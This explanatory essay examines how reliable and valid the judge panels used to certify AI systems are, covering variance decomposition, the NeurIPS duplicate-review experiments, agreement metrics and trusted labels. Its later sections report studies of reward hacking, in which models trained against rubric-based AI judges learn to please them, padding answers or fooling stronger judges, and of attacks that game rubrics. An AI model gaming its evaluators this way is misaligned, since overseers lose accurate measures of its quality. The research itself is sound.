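*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) estimated why scores varied in about 6,000 reviews for the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers scored papers out of 10. Differences in quality that reviewers agreed on contributed a variance of 1.28. Differences in how harshly reviewers scored added 0.24, and their individual views of particular papers added 1.27. The last figure includes day-to-day changes in a reviewer's judgment, because each reviewer scored a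 paper only once. Correcting for harshness would therefore have removed less than a sixth of the variance that didn't reflect agreed quality.

AI judges can show a similar pattern. In Epstein's wargame, the choice between Opus and Gemini explained only 1.0% of the variation in the rulings. After accounting for the action, the method, the judge and the combination of judge and method, 59.2% of the variation remained unexplained.

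### The standard error of a panel's score

Generalisability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed, splits the variance of a score among its sources. It then predicts how precise the score would be with other numbers of judges and items. In the simplest design, every judge rules on every item. With J judges and I items,

variance of the mean score = judge variance/J + item variance/I + remainder/(J × I)

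The judge variance is level noise. The item variance arises because the system answers some questions better than others. The remainder combines pattern noise and occasion noise.

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points for judge severity, 40 for items and 25 for the remaining variation. With three judges and 200 items, the variance of the mean score is 4²/3 + 40²/200 + 25²/600 = 5.3 + 8.0 + 1.0 = 14.4, so the standard error is 3.8 points.

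| Judges | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 400 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 2.8 |

With three judges and 200 items, doubling either number brings the total to 1,200 rulings, but doubling the items reduces the standard error more. At 400 items, doubling the judges helps more, because differences in the judges' severity then contribute more to the error than the sampling of items does. With only three judges, the standard error cannot fall below 2.3, however many items they rule on.

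Panel variance excludes chance differences in which items the certifier chose. If three other judges marked the same 200 answers, only the first and last terms would matter. They add up to 6.4, which gives an SD of 2.5 points. Two such panels would typically differ by about √(2 × 6.4) = 3.6 points.

#### The error that more items hide

An evaluator who averages the three marks for each answer and computes an ordinary standard error from the 200 averages gets 3.0 instead of the full 3.8. The lower figure correctly estimates how much the score would vary if the same three judges marked another 200 answers, but it leaves out the chance that other judges would have been stricter. With 2,000 answers, the ordinary standard error would fall to about 1.0 while the full one would still be 2.5, so a bigger test can make a result look much more certain than it is.

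*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small on safety ratings and on a task about political views. The safety data came from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, and Messing is affiliated with MLCommons. Three AI judges rated 141 responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating every ruling eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

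Repetition helps so little because it reduces only occasion noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated marks for 120 written requests. When one AI judge marked the requests five times with the same prompt, the marks agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93. But the generalisability coefficient, the share of score variance that would carry over to other suitable judges and prompts, was only 0.74 for a single run. Running the same judge five times raised it to 0.78, while running three different judges once each raised it to 0.87. Lowering the randomness of a model's output has the same limitation, since it makes one judge more consistent but doesn't show how another judge would have marked the requests.

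These coefficients measure how reliably the requests are ranked, and a judge who is equally strict on every request doesn't change the ranking. When Kishore also counted differences in strictness as error, the coefficient for one judge and one run fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A certifier that issues passes and fails needs this second kind of coefficient.

#### What the formula cannot detect

The formula does not account for severity that all the judges share. If every judge in the pool is 5 points too strict, the score is 5 points too low, but the judges' SD is still 4 and the standard error is still 3.8. The formula also does not distinguish mistakes that the judges share on particular items from differences between the items.

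A shared bias can make a panel look more reliable. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all the simulated AI judges but not into the human ones. The AI judges then agreed on which answers were better partly because they all preferred longer ones. None of the reliability checks revealed this preference, which showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human marks with the length of each answer.

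### When the score is close to the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a system's true score, the average it would get over all suitable items and judges, is 72. With a standard error of 3.8, the system is 2/3.8 = 0.53 standard errors above the pass mark, so it fails about 30% of the time. A system 2 points below the pass mark passes about 30% of the time. A certifier can set a grey zone around the pass mark, convene a second panel or publish an interval with the score.

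The certifier gives no verdict on scores in a grey zone around the pass mark. To limit wrongful passes to 5%, the zone must extend 1.64 × 3.8 = 6.2 points above the mark. If it extends equally far below, the system with a true score of 72 fails only 1.5% of the time, but it passes only 13% of the time and gets no verdict about 85% of the time.

A second panel helps only modestly. If three new judges mark the same 200 answers and the certifier averages all six, the standard error falls to 3.3 and the chance of a wrongful failure to 27%. Adding 200 new items as well lowers the chance to 23%. The second panel is more useful if the certificate covers only the original 200 answers. If the system's true score on those is 72, the chance of a wrongful failure falls from 21% to 13%.

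The certifier has to set the rule for a second panel in advance. Suppose a developer that fails may demand a new test, with new judges and items, and needs to pass only one of the two. A system 2 points below the pass mark then passes 51% of the time instead of 30%. Averaging the two results avoids this.

Publishing an interval leaves the decision to the reader. A measured score of 72 would have a 95% interval of about 65 to 79. But the width of the interval depends on how much judges vary in severity, and three judges are too few to estimate that well. If severities follow a normal distribution, an SD of 4 estimated from three judges is compatible with a true SD anywhere from about 2 to 25. With 20 judges, the range narrows to about 3 to 6. A certifier can have a large pool of judges mark the same small set once, estimate the SD from their marks, and use it for later panels of three.

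A certifier may treat its panel as fixed, so that the certificate covers only the verdicts of those named judges. In Kishore's simulation, this raised the generalisability coefficient of a design with three AI judges and four prompts from 0.93 to 0.98 without any new data. This is legitimate as long as the certifier discloses it on the certificate. A reader who wants to know what competent judges in general would think should use the lower figure.

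### Comparing systems instead of passing them

When the same judges mark two systems on the same items, the judges' general severity cancels out, but each judge's tendency to favour one system remains. Adding items does not reduce this tendency, because a judge that favours a system's style will favour it on every question.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the effect with 42 systems, nine AI judges and a scale from 0 to 5. On 30 questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, a single judge could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.63 points. Two equal systems would differ by that much only 5% of the time. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, the threshold fell only to 0.54. Anand also found 17 published papers claiming improvements on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points on the same scale, and all 17 were below the threshold.

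The nine judges included one deliberately weak model and one outdated model, which made judges look more variable than they need to be. Dropping these two and a duplicate cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 questions from 25 to 5. Anand first used a generic rubric. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, wider scale and reference answers cut the number needed from 18 to 3 in a matched comparison. A certifier should therefore improve its rubric and remove poor judges before it pays for a larger panel.

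Judges were even more consistent when asked which of two answers was better. In a smaller test with 11 systems and four judges, a single judge could in principle reach a reliability of 0.986, compared with 0.80 or less for marks on MT-Bench. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

### Two committees for the same papers

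These formulas predict what another panel would decide. NeurIPS has twice tested how often a second panel agrees by sending the same papers to two committees. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the selection of papers, chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two groups and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. The committees made their decisions independently, and 166 papers completed the process.

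*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The organisers duplicated a random 10% of the papers, gave each twice the usual number of reviewers, and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. They did not tell the committees about the experiment, but authors knew about it and replied to each set of reviews separately.

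| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The chance figures are for committees that each accept their usual share of papers at random. The real committees did better, but their agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect (kappa was 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021). There was no sign that the process became less consistent as the conference grew more than fivefold.

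In 2021, the committees agreed on 77% of papers, but half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The first figure sounds better because most papers were easy to reject. An author with an accepted paper, or a developer with a certificate that few applicants get, should care more about the second.

The two committees agreed less on rarer honours. In 2021 one selected 29 papers for special presentations and the other selected 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both. The choice of panel would probably also matter more for a best-model award than for a pass mark that a quarter of models reach.

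For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Averaging the reviewers' scores within each committee improved agreement between the committees less than the variances suggest. With the 2014 figures, the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. Cortes and Lawrence calculated 0.50, but this applies to two single reviewers. The actual correlation between the committees was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Reviewers on the same committee may have shared opinions that the other committee did not, which would make the formula overestimate the correlation between committees.

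Discussion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees was already only 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers, and it rose only to 0.586 afterwards.

Area chairs later reviewed some of the papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of their answers, they called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's decision. A grey zone for borderline cases could reduce disagreement. Area chairs had marked decisions that could easily go the other way, and when the organisers counted those as compatible with the opposite decision, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. In some of the remaining cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or another major flaw that the other had missed. Such a finding is more useful to a certifier than another vote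 because somebody can check it.

Conference reviewers also judge novelty and interest, so a jury that only checks a proof might agree more often. Some authors put more effort into defending the copy with better scores, but this probably did not change the result much. In 50 cases the authors replied only to the reviews of the better-scored copy, and just two of those papers were accepted.

#### Experts marking law answers

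There is less evidence from people who grade AI outputs. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, three blind reviewers marked the same 15 AI-written answers. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the marks that reflects the answers themselves, was 0.69 for one reviewer and 0.87 for the average of three. The second figure predicts how well another panel of three would match this one. No second panel marked the answers, and the NeurIPS results suggest such predictions can be too high.

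Some disagreements concern only a few items but are very stable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners and 26 AI judges on 15 marking decisions from Thai bar-exam essays. All 29 broadly agreed on 12 of the decisions. On the other three, one examiner disagreed with the other two. If a third of all examiners shared the minority view, they would be the majority on 26% of randomly chosen panels of three, so a candidate's mark would depend on which examiners were chosen. Of the AI judges, 22 sided with the two examiners and only one came close to the third. An all-AI panel would probably have reported near-agreement on decisions that divided the human examiners.

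### Why agreement figures mislead

Certifiers often summarise a panel's reliability in a single agreement figure. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers and found that they handled ties, abstentions and unreadable answers differently, and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. These choices can greatly change the figure.

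Suppose two judges rule on 100 outputs. They both pass 50 and both fail 10. They disagree on 10, with each judge passing 5 that the other fails. On the other 30, judge A abstains, while judge B passes 15 and fails 15.

| Treatment of abstentions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Leave those outputs out | 86% | 0.58 |
| Count an abstention as a fail | 75% | 0.48 |
| Treat "abstain" as a third verdict | 60% | 0.30 |

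Leaving out the outputs that either judge declined to rule on shows how well the judges agree on the rest. Those are likely to be the easier cases, so a certifier that reports the 86% should add that it covers only 70% of the outputs. The NeurIPS figures involve a similar choice. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment after seeing their first reviews, and these count as agreements in the 23.0% figure. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

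Ties have the same effect in comparisons of two answers. If judges agree on 85 of 100 pairs with a clear winner but on only 20 of 50 pairs that at least one of them called a tie, agreement is 85% without the ties and 70% with them.

Agreement between judges also depends on the scale. Two judges who give an answer 69 and 71 out of 100 differ by only 2 points, but if the pass mark is 70, one fails it and the other passes it. In *BenGER*, converting the reviewers' raw marks to grade points lowered the reliability of their average from 0.87 to 0.83. Judges can also use fewer values than the scale allows. Amin and colleagues asked AI judges for probabilities and found that one used only eight different values.

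A high rate of agreement between real panels can also mean little when one verdict dominates. The two 2021 NeurIPS committees flagged 23 and 22 of the duplicated papers for ethical review, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. They still agreed on 95.6% of the papers, although their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.11. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI judges of safety with high raw agreement but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48.

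Rao and Callison-Burch show that on pass-or-fail data, five common measures, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, always give the same number, so reporting all five provides no more evidence than reporting one. Kappa adds some information because it falls below that number when one judge passes more outputs than the other.

Pooling rulings across criteria can hide low agreement on one of them. In another of their examples, a rubric has one easy criterion with a kappa of 0.9 and one hard, rarely met criterion with a kappa of 0.2. The average is 0.55, but pooling all the rulings gives a kappa above 0.8. If the hard criterion concerns dangerous advice, someone who sees only the pooled figure will miss the low agreement on the most important criterion.

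The simplest remedy is to publish the full table of verdicts for each criterion, including abstentions and ties. Readers can then calculate whichever figure they need and see which kind of error is more common, which kappa does not show. Suppose a trusted set of labels has 50 safe and 50 unsafe answers. A judge that misses ten unsafe answers and wrongly flags two safe ones gets a kappa of 0.76, and so does a judge that misses two unsafe answers and wrongly flags ten safe ones.

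### What to put on the certificate

A certificate for a jury's result needs some entries that a certificate for a mechanically scored test does not. The table shows these entries for the invented test with a pass mark of 70.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Judges | Three, drawn at random from a pool of 20 and ruling separately |
| Items | 200, all marked by every judge |
| Result | 72, with a 95% interval of 65 to 79 that allows for other judges and other items |
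| Repeat-run changes | Judges re-marked 50 answers, and 6% of their pass-or-fail rulings changed |
| Agreement | Full table of verdicts, with abstentions shown separately |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | 600 for the overall score; 30, on ten items, for the claim about medication advice |

The number of rulings is misleading without the numbers of judges and items. Treating the 600 rulings as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points, half the correct figure. The test's score for medication advice is far less precise than its overall score. With three judges and ten items, its standard error is about 14 points. If the certificate lists scores of 85 on medication advice and 72 overall, the difference could easily be due to which ten questions were chosen.

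Anand examined 227 papers that used AI judges to compare systems and found that only about one in five reported whether the evaluation had run more than once. In Anand's own experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges always gave the same verdict. For AI judges, the certifier should therefore check that each repeat produced a new response. Human judges may remember their first verdict, so the certifier should wait before asking again and mix the answers already judged with new ones.

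## Whether an agreed verdict is a correct one

Suppose a jury compares pairs of safety reports, and every judge always picks the longer one. The judges would agree on every pair, give the same verdicts if asked again, and match any other panel of the same kind. But they would be measuring length, so a developer could win by padding its report.

This jury is perfectly reliable, meaning that repeated judging always gives the same answer. But it lacks validity, which is the extent to which an answer is right for the claim it supports. Validity depends on the claim, since the same jury would be an excellent test of which report is longer.

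### What agreement leaves unproved

The argument "the judges agree, so the result is sound" depends on four premises:

| Premise | What can support it |
|---|---|
| The judges gave the same verdict | The record of their rulings |
| They did not agree by chance or by copying one another | Agreement corrected for chance, and separate rulings |
| Another panel would give the same verdict | A second panel |
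| The verdict depends on the quality named on the certificate | Evidence from outside the jury |

The jury that prefers longer reports satisfies every premise except the last, and adding similar judges would not help. Real juries also agree on wrong answers, as they did in about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts that Kohli recorded.

### Where outside evidence comes from

A certifier can test a jury by slipping in items with known answers, such as medical notes with one fact removed. These items can also show whether a fix to the jury works. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that telling AI judges to check for completeness barely helped them notice missing facts. The judges improved somewhat only when they compared each fact in the transcript with the note. A small set of planted errors proves little, because a jury that misses 10% of such errors still has a 4% chance of catching all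 30 in a set (0.9³⁰). Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make.

Later events can settle some verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients, including who had died or had complications. Outcomes are much less useful for checking verdicts about rare disasters. Suppose a jury accepts an argument that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident each year. A year without an incident has a probability of 99.9% if the jury is right and 95% if the true risk is 1 in 20, so it hardly favours either figure.

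Where it is available, formal proof is the strongest evidence that a verdict is correct. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A judge reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it, but a computer can check it. On 21 November, the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed both the formal statement and the proof, according to Faisal's *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

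The computer check of the proof establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that anyone understands why. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will withhold the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

If none of these is available, better-informed experts can judge a random sample again without seeing the first verdicts. The sample has to include outputs on which the jury agreed, since the jurors may all have made the same mistake. This can reveal serious failures. In an evaluation of an AI system for children's medicine that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when the same judges had to choose between pass and fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the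 answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Some claims cannot be checked against outside evidence. Nobody can observe how a system will behave in situations that have not yet arisen, and informed people may disagree in good faith about whether a news summary is neutral. A majority vote among experts, which Goldfarb and colleagues use as a last resort, does not show that the minority was wrong. In such cases the certificate should report the vote, for example that seven of nine experts found the summary neutral, rather than state that the summary is neutral.

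### Correcting cheap rulings with trusted labels

Expert verdicts are expensive, so a certifier may want to combine a few of them with many AI rulings. The certifier treats the experts' verdicts as correct, estimates the AI judge's average error on the outputs they judged, and subtracts that error from the AI judge's result on the rest.

Suppose an AI judge passes 78% of 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 400, chosen at random, and pass 272 of them, or 68%. The AI judge passes 304 of the same 400, or 76%, so its pass rate is 8 points too high. The corrected pass rate for the 10,000 outputs is 78 − 8 = 70%.

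The correction works even though the judge makes mistakes in both directions. If the judge passed 44 outputs that the experts failed and failed 12 that they passed, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 points from the experts' 400 labels alone. Adding the judge's rulings therefore improves precision as much as about 220 extra expert labels would.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. In the simplest version of this idea, if a judge passes 95% of good outputs, 20% of bad ones and 77% overall, the share of good outputs is (0.77 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 76%. This calculation fails if the judge's error rates differ for a new system, for example because the system's mistakes are harder to spot. The certifier therefore needs fresh labels for each system it tests.

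### When the system is better than its judge

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many trusted labels an AI judge can save when each output is either right or wrong. If the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system being tested succeeds at its task, no unbiased correction of the judge's rulings can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Under these conditions, a certifier that would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, however many rulings the judge makes.

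An example shows why. Suppose a system is right on 950 of every 1,000 outputs, and the judge agrees with the trusted labels on 950 too. There are 50 real failures and 50 mistakes by the judge. Even if the judge catches every failure, half of the outputs it fails are false alarms. With unlimited cheap rulings, the number of trusted labels needed falls by a factor of 1 − c², where c is the correlation between the judge's rulings and the labels:

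| The judge's 50 mistakes | Trusted labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 526 |
| 25 false alarms, 25 missed failures | 776 |
| 50 missed failures | 1,000 |

The judge has 95% agreement in all three rows. In the last row it passes everything, so its rulings carry no information.

The limit held up well when Dorner and colleagues tested several AI judges on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Judges that gave yes-or-no rulings saved more than half of the labels only when they were leading models judging a much weaker one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges could in theory cut the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 250, but a certifier rarely has such a judge for the newest systems.

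Without any correction, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge uses its own answers to mark 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Systems A and B both get the same 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives A 95 and B 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the better systems get right everything that the judge does.

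AI judges can therefore reduce certifiers' costs for testing the best systems, but they cannot replace most of the trusted labels. The theorem also applies to human judges, such as crowd workers who are less accurate than the system they mark. The problem is harder when a system outperforms the best available experts, because nobody can supply trusted labels by judging the answers alone.

The main way to avoid this limit is to choose tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example, since a computer might be able to check one without being able to find it. Certifiers can also split long work into parts and have experts or programs check each one, though this may miss omissions. The limit may not apply to such checks because it assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

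### Rubrics that reward the wrong answers

The last premise can also fail because of the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers from a shop's assistant. A judge applying this rubric may reward a fluent answer that promises 60 days to return electronics when the shop allows only 30.

The researchers, who work at Amazon, tested how easily rubrics from six sources could be exploited. One AI model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge marked them out of 10. Another model, which saw neither the attack strategy nor the mark, checked whether answers that scored at least 7 really violated the purpose. Separately, the researchers measured how well three AI judges agreed when they used each rubric:

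| Source of the rubric | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

High agreement on a rubric is little evidence that it rewards the right things. The rubrics with the second-highest agreement were the easiest to exploit, and those with the lowest agreement were the hardest. High agreement is not a bad sign either, since AgentEval's rubrics did well on both agreement and resistance to exploitation.

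Roy and colleagues then rewrote the PReMISE criteria, for example by naming answers that should earn no reward and capping some scores. Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed, moving from 0.531 to 0.519. A certifier that tracked only agreement would have seen no reason to prefer the new version. The attack rates are rough, since human reviewers confirmed only 72.7% of a sample of the violations the checking model flagged. A more skilful attacker might also succeed more often.

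### Systems that learn to please their judges

An exploitable rubric does more damage once a developer trains a system on it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to score well on medical rubrics, using a fairly accurate AI judge. Three stronger AI judges compared the model's answers from before and after this training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

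The judges without the rubric found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

This experiment produced two conflicting verdicts from the same kind of jury, so judging which is correct requires outside evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to providing it, because it uses criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. Training raised a small model's score on the usual rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the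 physicians' criteria for that case. However, an AI judge applied the criteria, so the study does not show what physicians would have thought of the answers.

The researchers attribute much of the damage to adding up points. A model that omits the decision to seek urgent care can regain the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. They therefore grouped related criteria, gave points only when an answer met the whole group, and added conditions that cancel a group's points. The trained model's score rose to 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and to 35.0 on the usual rubrics. The untrained model still scored much higher on the physicians' criteria.

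A certifier can check whether a system is learning to please its judge by scoring successive versions with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias cannot make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so diverging scores suggest that this is happening. But matching scores do not prove quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against AI judges could also deceive a stronger judge and score well on a public benchmark.

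Developers can cause the same problem without training, by trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another. The prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A certifier should ask which judges and rubrics a developer used, choose different ones, and test on cases whose results have never guided a revision.

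### Correcting a verdict afterwards

Some wrong verdicts will get through, so a certifier needs a way to correct them. Written reasons make this much easier. If a judge writes that a proof fails because it ignores negative numbers, the developer can point to the page that covers them. Epstein also recommends having someone who did not write the rubric audit the judging record.

Published dissents let outsiders check verdicts that favour the developer. If two judges pass a proof and the third describes a gap in it, any mathematician can check whether the gap is real. Publishing dissents may expose judges to pressure from developers, but the certifier can publish the reasons without the judges' names.

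An appeal should go to a new panel that does not know the first verdict. A second verdict from the same judges is weak evidence, since Epstein's AI judges changed about one outcome in seven when asked again without any new argument.

Appeals can favour developers with money and time, because only failures are appealed, so chance can only help the appellant. Suppose an unsound system fails 70% of the time, and a sound one passes 70% of the time. If the panels' errors are independent, the chances of a certificate are:

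| Rule | Unsound system | Sound system |
|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 30% | 70% |
| One pass in three tries is enough | 66% | 97% |
| The majority of three panels decides | 22% | 78% |

An unsound system from a rich developer who can pay for two appeals is almost as likely to get a certificate as a sound system from a small developer who gets only one try. The extra tries help less if all panels share the same blind spots, but they still give the richer developer an advantage.

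Banning appeals would be a poor solution, because it would leave sound systems that fail without a remedy. Suppose 50 sound and 50 unsound systems apply, and every system that fails gets one appeal, whose verdict replaces the first. Appeals make the process fairer to developers, since the number of sound systems that fail drops from 15 to between 4 and 5. But they also make the certificate less trustworthy for customers, because the share of certificates held by unsound systems rises from 30% to 36%.

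Counting every panel's verdict removes most of this advantage, as the majority rule in the table shows. The certifier can also require each appeal to identify a specific mistake, and refund the fee if the appeal succeeds. It should also review a random sample of passes and let outsiders challenge passes, to catch errors in the developer's favour. Publishing the number of attempts would let readers see whether a system passed on its first try or its third.

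Withdrawal is for errors found after the certificate is in use. ARC Prize can already remove a score when someone breaks its rules, but a verdict can be wrong even if everyone behaved honestly. The certifier should decide in advance what evidence will lead to withdrawal. For medical AI, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose preset criteria for undoing a change when clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores improve.

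The certifier also has to find out which certificates an error affects. If one judge misread one proof, the certifier can correct that certificate alone. But if the rubric omitted something essential, such as whether a medical note keeps the emergency instructions, the certifier has to review every certificate issued under it, including those on which the judges all agreed.
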